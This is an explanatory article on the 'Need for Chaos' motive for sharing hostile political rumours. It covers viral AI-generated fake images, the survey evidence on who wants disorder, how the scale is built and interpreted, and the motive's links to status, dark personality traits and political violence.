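# People who spread AI-generated misinformation to cause chaos

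## Sharing a falsehood without believing it

Some people spread hostile political claims because they want disorder, whether or not they think the claims are true. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, named this motive the Need for Chaos. They define it as a wish to start afresh by destroying the existing order and its institutions, and measure it with a questionnaire. Their evidence comes from surveys of Americans between 2018 and 2022 and concerns ordinary rumours already circulating online. Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, sound and video on request, has since made it easy to create a rumour together with a photograph that seems to prove it. For now, researchers can mostly only infer whether people who want disorder treat such pictures the way they treat ordinary rumours.

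In September 2026, an AI-generated picture of President Donald Trump kissing a White House aide, Natalie Harp, on a golf course spread across social media in clear and blurry versions. For *Images of Trump kissing Natalie Harp went viral. They're AI-generated fakes*, Nover and Waldvogel (2026) contacted the X user behind one of the first viral posts. The user had found a blurry copy on X and used ChatGPT to brighten it, but didn't fix the woman's hand, which had six fingers. In the caption, the user wrote that such a photo could once have ended a politician's career and now barely interrupts the news. The post drew more than 10 million views, and the user told the reporters it was a joke.

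Someone can share a picture as a joke without believing it is real. But the explanation came four days after the post, once other people had publicly debunked the picture, so it does not settle what the user believed at the time. Keith Edwards, a left-wing YouTuber, used the same picture in a video thumbnail. He told the reporters that his team had not checked where it came from or whether the woman was Harp. The thumbnail was still up when their article appeared.

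### Believing and sharing

An older case is clearer because two people reacted differently to the same correction. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, an image of a crying child holding a puppy in a boat spread on X, often with criticism of the Biden administration's disaster response. X users attached a note saying that AI had probably made it. According to Michigan Public's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024), Senator Mike Lee deleted his post. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, kept hers and wrote that she did not know where the photo came from and that "honestly, it doesn't matter", because it stood for real suffering. Unlike Kremer's post, Lee's seems to have depended on the picture being real, or at least passing for real.

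Survey researchers therefore ask about belief and sharing separately. Petersen and colleagues, who point out that sharing is a public act while belief is private, showed people a series of rumours and asked them to rate whether each was true and whether they might share it on social media. The second rating measures sharing intentions, which are what respondents say they would share rather than what they have been observed sharing. Party loyalty was more strongly associated with belief than with sharing intentions, while the Need for Chaos had, if anything, a stronger association with sharing intentions.

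*Why Do People Share Political Information and Misinformation Online?* (Perach and colleagues, 2023) surveyed Twitter users about political stories that they had recently reposted and that fact-checkers disputed. Of the 59 people who took part, 43 had thought the story true, 6 had thought it false and 6 said its truth did not matter, so about one in five had shared a story without believing it. The true proportion could well be higher, because fewer than 3 per cent of the 2,300 people invited replied, and someone who had knowingly spread a falsehood had little reason to answer a stranger's questions about it.

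*Who knowingly shares false political information online?* reports a 2022 survey of 2,001 Americans, in which 14 per cent agreed that they share political information on social media even though they believe it "may be false". The wording is loose enough that both a person who forwards an unchecked warning and a practised liar could honestly agree with it. The paper interprets agreement as anything from a careless disregard for truth to outright deception, so the 14 per cent are best understood as people who say they share political information they doubt.

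### Six reasons, one picture

Researchers have identified at least six reasons for sharing a false political story: thinking it true, helping one's party, amusing friends, earning money or attention, exposing the other side's lies, and causing disorder. Sharevski, Pieroni and colleagues (2022) interviewed 235 American social media users for *Folk Models of Misinformation on Social Media* and found that they saw similar purposes in misinformation: to serve as political ammunition, stir up trouble, make money and entertain. Nobody has surveyed the people who reposted the Trump picture, so what follows applies findings about ordinary rumours to it.

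People who share an AI-generated picture because they think it is real should lose interest, or delete their post, once somebody points out a flaw such as a sixth finger. The same should be true of people with a similar motive, who share a story to warn others just in case. Low-income adults in *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (2025) described sharing as a duty to protect their community, and they put that duty ahead of being certain that a story was true. They still minded if it was false, and several described regretting and correcting their mistakes.

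Party loyalty predicts which fakes people share. A Democrat who wants to hurt Trump will pass on this picture and ignore an equally crude fake of a Democratic president. Partisans in the surveys by Petersen and colleagues behaved much like this, endorsing rumours about their opponents and resisting rumours about their own side. The effect of a correction is less clear. An expert interviewed by the German broadcaster DW said that much AI political imagery is obviously fake and is meant to push a message, not to deceive. If a partisan sees the kiss that way, pointing out the extra finger may not stop them from sharing it.

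An extra finger in a fake picture may even improve it for somebody who wants to amuse friends. Such a person would share a funny fake of any politician and stop sharing it once it was no longer funny.

The politician hardly matters to people who post for money and attention. Michigan Public describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found people in developing countries teaching one another to make popular AI images so that Facebook would pay them. The payments can exceed a typical local monthly income. Someone paid this way posts the kiss because it is getting views, and a correction matters to them only if it reduces their views or pay.

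People who share a falsehood to expose the other side's lies post it because it is false. One person might circle the sixth finger in the picture to warn others that it is fake. A Trump supporter might repost it to show what Democrats will stoop to, which is similar to how the White House responded when it blamed Democrats for the fake. If the photo turned out to be genuine, these sharers would be the ones with reason to delete their posts. A simple count of reposts doesn't distinguish them from the people they are arguing against.

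Another motive is the wish for disorder. A chaos-seeker, meaning a person who scores high on the Need for Chaos scale, would be expected to share the picture of the kiss because it might damage Trump, and to share a fake that damages Trump's opponents just as readily. Learning that the picture is artificial should make little difference. This willingness to damage either party distinguishes chaos-seekers from partisans, but not from jokers, who are also indifferent to party and to truth. Chaos-seekers and jokers differ in what they hope will happen next, which a repost does not record, so researchers have to ask them and rely on their answers.

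People rarely say they share political material to cause disorder. Perach and colleagues had 470 Americans who share political material online rate 92 possible reasons for doing so. "To inform people" averaged 3.81, while wanting to create chaos or panic averaged 1.22, among the lowest ratings. The low average could mean that the motive is rare or that few people admit to it. The researchers placed the chaos item in a cluster of reasons they called attack or manipulation of others. People who scored higher on that cluster were more likely to say they had shared false political information deliberately, but also more likely to say they had done so by accident. Even a hostile motive therefore does not clearly distinguish people who knowingly share falsehoods from those who share them by mistake.

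### What the terms mean

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the sharer's intent, while disinformation is false information that somebody spreads to deceive. MediaWell's *How Misinformation Spreads* notes, however, that misinformation often means only falsehoods spread unintentionally. Someone who posts a fake without caring whether it is true isn't making an honest mistake and may not be trying to fool anyone, so the post may fit only the wider definition of misinformation.

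Intent belongs to the person posting, so it can change with every repost. In early 2026, a self-described parody account on X published AI-made pictures of New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as a small child with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. PolitiFact reported that the account admitted one of them was fake and joked that it had made Mamdani a baby on purpose. *Photo Of Young Zohran Mamdani With Jeffrey Epstein* (Duke, 2026) documents that, within a day or so, the account of the broadcaster Alex Jones had shared a post that used one of the pictures as evidence for a false claim about who Mamdani's father was. Whether that later post was disinformation depends on what the people behind it believed, which can't be determined by analyzing the image.

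A hostile political rumour is a claim that damages a politician or political group and has little evidence behind it when people pass it on. Some of these rumours later turn out to be true.

Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video that generative AI has made or altered. The alteration can be slight. In January 2026 the White House posted a realistic picture of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong crying after her arrest. The arrest was real, as Fortune (2026) reported, but the tears had been edited into a photograph that the Homeland Security secretary's account had already published. Synthetic media also need not be deceptive. Deepfakes are AI-made pictures, video and audio of real people, and *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) concludes that only a fraction of political ones are deceptive.

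### What the usual remedies tell people

An AI label is a notice on a post saying that AI made or altered the content, or that the content may mislead. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, showing where the file came from and how it was edited. A fact-check is a published investigation of whether a claim is true. An accuracy reminder prompts people to think about whether something is true before they share it.

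Labels often rely on a watermark, a hidden signal that an AI company builds into the pictures its software makes. ABC7 New York's *Images of NYC Mayor Zohran Mamdani with Jeffrey Epstein are AI-generated* used Google's watermark to show that Google's models had made or edited the Mamdani pictures. Such tools matter more as visible flaws disappear. Renée DiResta, who studies propaganda at Georgetown University, told Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* (2026) that it has become virtually impossible to tell AI photos and audio from real ones unaided. But the Trump picture suggests that detection is only part of the problem. Anyone who counted fingers could see its flaw, and commenters quickly pointed it out, yet millions of people saw the picture anyway. Some of those who passed it on had missed the flaw, and others presumably did not care.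 The view count doesn't show how many of each there were.

All four remedies supply information about truth or origin, or prompt people to think about it. Someone who shares a falsehood by mistake lacks that information or hasn't thought about it. *Who knowingly shares false political information online?* points out that a reminder about accuracy will do little for someone who does not care about accuracy. A label may still help when the sharer does not mind that a picture is fake, because it also reaches the sharer's followers, who may mind a good deal.

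### Reading the numbers

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things rise and fall together across a group. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. In *Who knowingly shares false political information online?*, the more strongly people agreed that they share doubtful political information, the more they tended to agree that they had said mean things to people on social media "just for kicks" (*r* = .53). Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of variation that the two answers share, here about 28 per cent. That is a lot for a survey of attitudes, but plenty of people still do one and not the other. The correlation between sharing doubtful information and following politics was only .05, or less than 1 per cent of the variation. It was still statistically significant because, with 2,001 respondents, even very small correlations are.

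The other kind of number measures how far an outcome moves when a trait rises by one standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a respondent and the average. Petersen and colleagues report that respondents one standard deviation higher in Need for Chaos scored about 10 percentage points higher on intention to share hostile rumours, and about 7 points higher on belief in them. These are points on the answer scale, so the result does not mean that 10 per cent more people would share the rumours. Respondents chose among five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Each step between answers is therefore worth 25 points, and a 10-point rise is two-fifths of a step.

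Some studies also express the outcome in standard deviations and report the result as β. In the survey about knowingly sharing false information, the Need for Chaos had a β of .18 with the other measured traits held constant, so a score one standard deviation higher on the trait went with 0.18 standard deviations more admitted sharing. It was the strongest positive predictor in that analysis, though a modest one. The .18 and the 10 points are in different units, so they can't be compared directly.

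Neither kind of number shows that one thing causes the other, and both can be too high because of the way some people answer surveys. Acquiescence bias is the tendency to answer "agree" or "yes" whatever the question, and careless respondents answer without reading, at random or dishonestly. Someone who ticks "agree" for every item will score high on both wanting to tear down society and willingness to share rumours. Enough people like that will produce a correlation between the two, even if none of them has ever shared a rumour or wanted to tear anything down.

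## The Need for Chaos scale and who scores high on it

### Eleven statements, cut to seven

The Need for Chaos scale is a short list of statements that people rate from 1 to 7 by how much they agree. Petersen and colleagues started with 11 statements about upending institutions, tearing down political hierarchies and rebuilding society from scratch. They gave these to a socially diverse sample of 1,004 American adults and ran a factor analysis, a technique for finding questions that people tend to answer alike. They kept the seven statements that were clearly worded and that people answered similarly enough to treat as measures of one thing. One of them is "I think society should be burned to the ground". Another, which doesn't mention politics, is about occasionally having an urge to destroy things of beauty.

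People answered the scale's seven statements very consistently, with a Cronbach's alpha (the usual measure of such consistency) of 0.90 out of a possible 1. A high alpha means that someone who agrees with one statement will probably agree with the others. It doesn't show why, since either a wish for destruction or a habit of agreeing with things would produce that pattern.

The researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.17, equivalent to answering about 2 out of 7, or "disagree". The standard deviation was 0.22, so a person one standard deviation above the average scores 0.39, which is still on the "disagree" side of neutral. So when a study reports what happens as the Need for Chaos rises by one standard deviation, much of the comparison is between people who firmly reject destruction and people who reject it less firmly. There is no official cutoff above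 which someone counts as a chaos-seeker.

Agreeing with any of the seven statements raises a person's score, so people who tend to agree with everything would score high. To counter this, the researchers later added two reverse-scored statements in favour of order, one about upholding order by doing the right thing and the other about preferring a society with clear rules to one where anything goes. In their American data, the nine-item version produced a very similar spread of scores and still seemed to measure one thing.

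The two additions worked badly in German. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (Bertrams and Krispenz, 2026) tested a translation on 817 German speakers on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The nine statements did not fit a single dimension but fitted three much better: enjoying destruction, wanting chaos in order to rebuild, and lacking a desire for order. Enjoying destruction and wanting to rebuild correlated at 0.63, but the two order statements, which made up the third dimension, correlated with them at only 0.13 and 0.23.

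One possible reason is that many people dislike talk of law and order but don't want to destroy anything. If the reversed statements mostly measure that dislike, they make the score less accurate and do little to correct for people's tendency to agree with statements. Bertrams and Krispenz prefer the seven-item version for German, though they had not planned the three-way split in advance. It is still unclear whether the English and German scales have the same structure.

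Scores are fairly stable. Bertrams and Krispenz report that Petersen's team gave the scale to the same people twice, at intervals from five and a half weeks to ten months, and found correlations of 0.69 and 0.72. The German figure was 0.76 after about 20 days. People mostly keep their place in the ranking, though with a good deal of movement. This pattern fits Petersen and colleagues' view that the Need for Chaos is not a fixed personality trait but a characteristic adaptation, meaning a way of thinking that develops when a certain kind of person meets a certain kind of situation. It doesn't prove their view, because an imperfect measure of a fixed trait would also give somewhat different results on different days.

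### How many people want chaos

Published estimates of how many people want chaos range from 3 per cent to 40 per cent, mostly because they count different people. The highest comes from *A “Need for Chaos” and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors*, an early draft by the scale's creators, which estimated that "up to 40 percent" of Americans had some leaning towards chaos. *Chaos Theory* (Darrach, 2020), an interview with Arceneaux for the Columbia Journalism Review, may explain why that figure is so high. It reports that 40 per cent of respondents "did not disagree" when asked about letting political and social institutions burn, a group that includes everyone who chose the neutral answer.

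Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues provide better figures in *Some people just want to watch the world burn* (2021). They put the seven statements to about 5,000 people each in the United States and Britain in December 2018, and to just over 1,000 each in Canada and Australia the following month. They then used latent profile analysis, which groups people by their pattern of answers instead of their total score, and found four patterns. The table gives the percentage of respondents in each.

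| Country | High Chaos | Rebuilders | Medium Chaos | Low Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 10 | 17 | 69 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 13 | 15 | 70 |
| Canada | 10 | 8 | 16 | 66 |
| Australia | 8 | 11 | 21 | 60 |

Together, the Rebuilders and High Chaos groups make up between 15 and 19 per cent, depending on the country, which the researchers round to "around 20 percent" in their conclusion. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*, an interview from early 2025, gives a total of about 15 per cent, made up of 5 per cent who want mayhem and 10 per cent who want society to start over. These are the American figures from the same study, so they are consistent with the researchers' total.

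It is unclear whether Rebuilders should count towards the total. On a scale where 4 is neutral, they averaged 4.40 on letting institutions burn, 4.34 on tearing institutions down and starting over, and 3.90 on burning society to the ground. These averages put the typical Rebuilder near neutral, although Arceneaux told Science News that rebuilders "tended to say yes" to burning institutions. The High Chaos group, which makes up 3 to 10 per cent of the public, is the only group whose members clearly agree with the scale's statements on average, scoring close to 6 on all seven.

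Even that range may partly reflect how the surveys were run. The High Chaos group made up 5 per cent of the American sample and 3 per cent of the British one, both surveyed by YouGov. It made up 10 per cent in Canada and 8 per cent in Australia, where a different company ran the surveys. Canadians could really be three times as likely as Britons to want destruction for its own sake, but the two companies' panels may also differ in who joins them or how carefully their members answer.

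In the German survey of 817 people, the highest score was 5.29, so nobody reached the High Chaos average of about 6. At the British rate of 3 per cent, there should have been about 25 such people. The sample was not representative, and Bertrams and Krispenz had removed a handful of people who failed an attention check or admitted that they weren't taking part seriously. Still, finding none is odd if the High Chaos group is a normal feature of Western publics. Careless answers could account for some of its members elsewhere.

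The Medium Chaos group is the largest after Low Chaos, but Arceneaux and colleagues mostly set it aside. Its members answered near the midpoint on everything, including other questionnaires, and in the United States and Britain they tended to admit that they don't take surveys seriously. Researchers who use only the total score can't easily exclude them. The Medium Chaos group averages about 3.8 across all seven statements, and the Rebuilders about 3.1. Someone who picks the middle answer every time therefore scores higher than a typical Rebuilder, who has thought about political institutions and partly wants them gone.

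### Rebuilders and destroyers

Rebuilders differ most sharply from the High Chaos group on pointless destruction. Rebuilders averaged 1.29, barely above the minimum, on feeling like destroying beautiful things, while the High Chaos group averaged 6.57. On getting a kick out of natural disasters abroad, the averages were 2.06 and 6.05. Bertrams and Krispenz found the same division in German data. A model that separated the statements about tearing down and starting over from those about enjoying destruction fitted better than a model with a single dimension. The two parts were still strongly related, so they are probably two leanings that often go together, with some people having only the milder one.

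Arceneaux and colleagues describe Rebuilders as having something like a social outlook and the High Chaos group as nihilists. They base this partly on the groups' political views, but these differ less clearly than the labels suggest, and the Rebuilders' views include little of a plan for a new society. In both the United States and Britain, Rebuilders and the High Chaos group were keener than the Low Chaos group to halt immigration. Rebuilders were more likely to say that newer lifestyles were breaking society down, and American Rebuilders were less convinced by free markets.

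The groups are easier to tell apart by what they say they would do. Respondents rated their chance of joining an illegal protest in the next few years from 0 to 10. After the researchers adjusted for demographics, personality and ideology, American Rebuilders scored 0.46 points higher than the Low Chaos group, and the High Chaos group scored 2.79 points higher than the Low Chaos group. In Britain the gaps were 0.41 and 0.92. Rebuilders in both countries were less likely to say they would vote. The American High Chaos group also said they were more likely than the Low Chaos group to attend lawful protests and to work for a party or candidate. They may be unusually energetic, or some of them may say yes to most questions.

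Arceneaux told Science News that Rebuilders "don't want to hurt people". Their questionnaire answers offer some support for this, since they mostly rejected the cruellest statements. But they were only mildly opposed to fantasising about a disaster that kills most of humanity so that a small group can start again (average 3.48).

### How losing status might lead to a wish for disorder

Petersen and colleagues think a craving for status turns into a Need for Chaos when it is frustrated. In their account, people can gain status through prestige, which others grant them for being good at something, or through dominance, which they get by making others afraid. Those who prefer dominance tend to feel entitled to a high position. In ordinary circumstances they often support the existing hierarchy, particularly if they benefit from it.

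The next step is a gap between the status such people think they deserve and the status they think they have. The gap need not be real, so even a comfortable person who feels overtaken can have it. People generally mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size, so the researchers expected losing status to matter more than failing to gain it. They also expected personal status to matter more than the status of one's group.

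Somebody in this position could try to work their way up, but if that seems slow or hopeless, upsetting the whole hierarchy may look more promising. Threatening to destroy things can make others wary and push them into soothing the person's pride. Conflict also favours people who are good at fighting, so a dominant person who stirs it up may do better than they did before. The researchers chose the word "chaos" partly for its original Greek sense, a state from which order is produced.

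One survey tested dominance and marginalisation together. It measured dominance with 14 statements about taking risks to gain status, and marginalisation with a loneliness questionnaire and a picture of a ten-step ladder on which people marked their place in society. People inclined to take risks for status and lonely people scored higher on the Need for Chaos, while people who put themselves near the top of the ladder scored lower.

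The theory depends more on how these traits combine. It predicts that wanting status goes with wanting chaos only among people who feel left out, and the results fit that prediction. The link between status-seeking and the Need for Chaos grew by 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1 for each standard deviation of extra loneliness, and shrank by 0.05 for each standard deviation higher that people placed themselves on the ladder. It disappeared among people who were not lonely at all or who saw themselves at the top.

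In another survey, Petersen and colleagues asked 1,006 white and 1,157 Black Americans whether they felt that their own deserved place in society was being taken away, and whether they felt held back from reaching it. They then asked the same two questions about the respondent's group. In an analysis of all four answers together, the feeling of personally losing one's place had the strongest link with the Need for Chaos. Each standard deviation increase in that feeling went with a score 0.05 higher, or about a third of a step on the original seven-point scale. Feeling personally held back went with a score 0.02 higher, and feeling that one's group was losing its place went with a score 0.02 lower. Feeling that one's group was held back had no link with the score.

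The ordering is clear and matches the prediction, but the effects are small. People who worry about their own position often worry about their group's too, so the −0.02 for group loss compares people with equal personal worries and doesn't mean that threats to a group make its members calmer.

Other evidence supports the theory less well. In the German sample, subjective social status had a correlation of only −0.10 with the seven-item scale, too weak to pass the test that Bertrams and Krispenz had set in advance. The correlation with narcissism was only slightly stronger, at 0.12, even though their narcissism questionnaire includes direct questions about striving for prestige or status. However, the theory is about status-seeking and exclusion together. Simple correlations don't test that combination, and the German study didn't test it in another way.

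A survey by Arceneaux and Truex, a political scientist at Princeton, poses a bigger difficulty for the status theory. They questioned 500 people a week during the 2024 American election, from late July until the inauguration in January 2025. According to Science News, people who felt low in status scored higher on the Need for Chaos, but so did people who felt high in status. Arceneaux explains this by saying that those at the top fear losing their advantage. This could well be true, but if feeling low and feeling high both count in favour of the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it. A proper test would check whether, among people who feel high in status, those who fear losing it are the ones who want chaos.

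### Does exclusion cause it?

All of this evidence is correlational, so causation could run in the other direction. Someone who talks about burning society down may lose friends over it and become lonely.

At least one experiment has tested whether exclusion raises people's scores on the Need for Chaos scale. Arceneaux told Darrach that his team had people play a game of catch on a computer screen until the other players stopped throwing them the ball. He said that being left out moved people "up a little bit" on the scale, and that people who already scored high reacted much more strongly, but he gave no numbers for either result. Petersen and colleagues mention "some experimental evidence" for an effect of marginalisation in a footnote, with details in their supplementary material, and are probably referring to the same experiment.

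Need for Chaos scores rose slightly after people were ignored by strangers in an on-screen game of catch, which is some reason to think that exclusion can cause a wish for chaos, at least briefly. The result is much weaker evidence about status, because a few minutes of being ignored is very different from years of feeling that one's place in society is slipping. The theory holds that this loss of status is the main driver, but the evidence for that is still correlational.

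### Race, sex, age and education

In the survey of white and Black Americans, white women had the lowest average Need for Chaos, at 0.22 on the scale from 0 to 1. White men averaged 0.25, Black women 0.28 and Black men 0.30. These results don't match how Arceneaux has described chaos-seekers in interviews. In 2020, he told Darrach that they were "overwhelmingly white", as well as younger, a bit more male and somewhat better off than average. Science News also described them in 2025 as skewing white and male.

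Black respondents scored higher on average on the Need for Chaos scale, but the link between worrying about status and wanting chaos was strongest among white men. Part of the confusion about who scores high comes from mixing up these two results. Petersen and colleagues explain the higher average by status worries, which Black men and women reported more of on every measure. They attribute these worries to racism and to a fear of losing what Black Americans have gained since earlier generations. White men worry less on average, but those who do worry react more strongly. The researchers call this aggrieved entitlement, meaning anger at losing a position one thinks one is owed.

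The part about white men has a weakness. Their stronger reaction was statistically distinguishable from other groups' for three of the four status worries, but not for personal loss, which the theory treats as the main cause.

Black women score a little lower than Black men on the Need for Chaos scale, although both groups worry about status equally. The researchers suggest that fear of opposing the system lowers Black women's Need for Chaos. Black respondents of both sexes were more afraid of this than white respondents. Black women who were more afraid scored lower on the scale, but fear made no such difference among Black men. The researchers looked for this explanation after seeing the averages, in an analysis they call exploratory, so it needs testing on new data before anyone relies on it.

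None of these differences is large. The widest gap, between white women and Black men, is 0.08, or roughly a third of a standard deviation, so people vary far more within each group than the groups do from one another. The white and Black samples were also recruited differently, which alone could shift an average by a few hundredths. The white sample was representative of white Americans, while the Black sample was a convenience sample, made up of whoever was easiest to reach.

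The results for age and sex are more consistent. Young people and men were more likely to be Rebuilders or High Chaos in all four countries that Arceneaux and colleagues studied. In *A need for chaos powers some Americans’ support for Elon Musk*, Young and Arceneaux (2025) report that people under 40 also scored highest in an early 2025 YouGov survey of 1,600 Americans. People who paid the least attention to politics scored high too, which seems at odds with the American High Chaos group's eagerness to volunteer for political parties.

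Less educated people are often said to score higher, but this seems to be true mainly of Rebuilders. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated the size of each profile among men with and without a degree, for four generations in four countries. Men without a degree were more likely to be Rebuilders in 13 of the 16 comparisons. Graduates were more likely to be in the High Chaos group in nine comparisons and less likely in six, with one tie. Among American millennial men, for instance, the High Chaos estimates were 4 per cent for graduates and 1 per cent for the rest. These estimates are unreliable because the High Chaos group is so small, but they don't suggest that its typical member is uneducated.

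### Dark traits and political violence

People who score high on the Need for Chaos scale also tend to score high on other unpleasant traits. Bertrams and Krispenz found a correlation of 0.46 with the dark core of personality, a general willingness to harm or exploit others for one's own ends. The correlation with psychopathy was 0.42 on a questionnaire that focuses on impulsive and antisocial behaviour, and 0.28 on one that focuses on callousness. Need for Chaos also correlated with misanthropy (0.29) and Machiavellianism (0.25), a taste for cold manipulation. People with better self-control scored lower on the scale (−0.27), as did people who placed more value on the dignity of each individual (−0.23).

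Petersen and colleagues found that they could reliably distinguish the Need for Chaos scale from measures of psychopathy and social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others. The German data are consistent with this, since even a correlation of 0.46 means that the two measures share only about a fifth of their variation.

The link with violence is at least as strong. In the German survey, the Need for Chaos correlated at 0.48 with the belief that political violence is justified and at 0.35 with willingness to support one's own group through illegal or violent means. Some of this overlap comes from what the scale measures, since wanting society burned to the ground is already close to endorsing violence.

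In *Need for Chaos and Dehumanization*, Landry, Druckman and Willer (2023) tested the link between the Need for Chaos and support for violence more strictly by including many rival explanations. They surveyed 2,003 American partisans in three samples and excluded people who failed attention checks. Their seven measures of support for violence ranged from general questions about whether it is ever justified to a news story about a man who shoots a woman at a meeting of the other party. They also measured aggression, dislike of the other party, strength of party identity and ideological extremity, among other things. Support for violence was most consistently linked to the Need for Chaos and to dehumanisation, which means seeing the other party's supporters as less than fully human.

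They suggest that the Need for Chaos gives people a reason to use extreme methods, while dehumanisation removes their moral restraint. They don't claim to have shown that either causes support for violence. They also found more support for partisan violence among people who defend the existing social order, so support for it doesn't come only from people who want to tear society down.

Nearly all of this evidence relies on what people say about themselves. One exception is an experiment by Petersen and colleagues in which people played the Hawk–Dove game for real money. Two players each choose whether to fight for a prize or back down. Fighting pays if the other player backs down and is costly if both fight. People with a high Need for Chaos were more likely to fight. This was only a game, but their choices had financial consequences, unlike answers on a questionnaire.

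*Who knowingly shares false political information online?* found that people who admitted sharing political information they doubted were also more likely to support political violence.

### A shifting link with party

Chaos-seekers have not reliably belonged to any one party. In all four countries in the 2021 study, people who put themselves on the far right were more likely to be in the High Chaos group than those on the far left. For an older man with an average personality and no degree, the chance of being in the group in Britain was 9 per cent on the far right and 2 per cent on the far left. In the United States it was 6 and 3 per cent. Canada also had plenty of High Chaos respondents on the left. The German survey found no link with conservatism and only a weak and unreliable one with right-wing authoritarianism. Bertrams and Krispenz had expected both links to be negative, since conservatives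 are supposed to like order. They suspect that order-loving conservatives and right-wing revolutionaries cancelled each other out.

In the United States, the link between Need for Chaos scores and voting seems to have changed. Arceneaux told Science News that high scores did not correlate with voting for Trump in 2016 or 2020. They did in the weekly survey from 2024, but he called that finding preliminary and said, "We don't know what changed."

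In Young and Arceneaux's 2025 survey, respondents who scored higher on the Need for Chaos scale had more trust in Trump, Elon Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency, which Musk was advising as it cut federal jobs and agencies. They had less trust in journalists, people in general and the federal government. These results held after the researchers controlled for party and ideology, so Republicans' support for a Republican president doesn't fully explain them.

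Trusting the president while distrusting the government he runs makes sense if people see him as taking it apart. On that reading, chaos-seekers supported him because he was breaking things they wanted broken, not because they had become more conservative, and they might support a left-wing politician who did the same. But Young and Arceneaux used only four of the scale's seven statements, and three of those four are about tearing society down and starting again. They left out the statements about enjoying disasters and destroying beautiful things. The people who trusted Musk may therefore have wanted to rebuild society more than to destroy it.

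If chaos-seekers have moved towards Trump, they may also have become choosier about whom they attack. The surveys in which they were willing to share rumours about both parties ended in February 2022, before any sign of the move.

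## What survey studies show about why chaos-seekers share rumours

To test whether people who want disorder pass on more misinformation, Petersen and colleagues showed respondents real rumours in five of their eight American surveys. Each survey included three or five rumours about each party, all of which were circulating widely online at the time. According to one, Barack Obama had been creating a "shadow-government" to take down Trump. According to another, the Republicans' tax bill stopped Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, from covering cancer treatment.

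### Rumours about both parties

The Need for Chaos had an average effect of about 10 points on willingness to share the rumours and 7 points on belief in them, but the results varied considerably between surveys. The effect on sharing was 4 points in one survey and 19 in another, and the effect on belief ranged from 2 to 15. Differences in the rumours and samples may explain some of this variation. It is safer to conclude that the link exists than that the effect on sharing is 10 points.

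People with higher scores were more willing to share rumours about either party. Democrats who scored high were more willing than other Democrats to share damaging stories about Democrats, and the same was true of Republicans. Party loyalty can't easily explain this, because ordinary partisans resisted rumours about their own side.

Petersen and colleagues suggest that the Need for Chaos and partisanship may be equally strong drivers of rumour-sharing, since their effects were roughly the same size. The comparison is loose, because it sets a difference of one standard deviation in the Need for Chaos against the whole difference between Democrats and Republicans. The analysis counted people who merely lean towards a party the same as its keenest supporters, so it could not show how much more a devoted partisan shares than a lukewarm one.

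The researchers also surveyed one group of people twice. When respondents' Need for Chaos changed between the two surveys, their endorsement of the rumours tended to change too. A stable trait such as a quarrelsome temperament can't explain this, because it would have been the same both times. But an event between the surveys, such as losing a job, could explain it if it made people both angrier at society and readier to think the worst of politicians.

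### Do chaos-seekers share more because they believe more?

High scorers were also more likely to believe the rumours, which may partly explain why they were more willing to share them. Someone who thinks so badly of politicians that almost any scandal sounds plausible will believe rumours about both parties and, like anyone else, share some of what they believe. In these surveys they would look much like a chaos-seeker, even if they only wanted to inform people. Petersen and colleagues adjusted their sharing results for party, education, gender, income, age and race, but not for whether respondents believed the rumours, so the 10 points include any sharing that happened because people thought the stories were true.

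Christina Farhart, a political scientist at Carleton College, and three colleagues tried to separate the two in *By any memes necessary*, published in *Research & Politics* in 2023. As Dolan (2023) reports in *The “need for chaos” is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories*, they surveyed 3,336 Americans in December 2018 who supported or leaned towards one of the two main parties. They asked whether respondents believed each of six conspiracy theories and would share it on social media. In one theory, Trump was plotting with secret societies of white supremacists to take control of the country. In another, Robert Mueller's investigation of Trump's campaign was really an investigation of crimes by the Clintons and Obama.

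Belief was the strongest predictor of willingness to share. But people who scored higher on the Need for Chaos scale were more willing to share all six theories even after accounting for belief, which the earlier analyses did not do. Dolan doesn't give the size of either effect, so it is hard to say how much of the original 10 points belief would explain.

This result gives some support to the idea that chaos-seekers share rumours they don't believe. Among people who believe a theory to the same degree, those who want chaos are more willing to pass it on. But many of them may half believe it. Someone who thinks a rumour is probably true and also hopes it will do damage has two reasons to share it, and nothing in the result suggests that hoping to do damage would be enough on its own.

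Farhart and her colleagues also tested whether people share conspiracy theories to sound the alarm when they feel their side is losing. Instead, people who thought their side was winning were more willing to share. Party and ideology did not reliably predict sharing, although *Study finds conservatives with a need for chaos...* (Dolan, 2021) describes research by Lawson and Kakkar that suggests otherwise. The rumour surveys also show a clear partisan pattern. One possible explanation for the difference is that party loyalty works mainly by shaping what people believe, so it would predict little once the researchers had measured belief directly.

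### The reasons people give

Petersen and colleagues argue that hostile rumours help people who want conflict. The rumours can rally people who feel the same way and turn neutral people against the target. They can also waste opponents' time on rebuttals or make the sharer look dominant. The surveys tested only the first of these uses, comparing it with more ordinary reasons for sharing.

In one survey, respondents picked the rumours they were most motivated to share from six about Democrats and six about Republicans. They then rated how much they agreed with four possible reasons for sharing them, using a seven-point scale. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much agreement with each reason changed for each standard deviation increase in Need for Chaos.

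| Reason for sharing the rumour | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| It helped mobilise people against groups the respondent disliked | +0.04 |
| Friends would find it amusing | +0.04 |
| It would have the largest consequences if true | +0.01 (not statistically significant) |
| It came closest to the truth | −0.03 |

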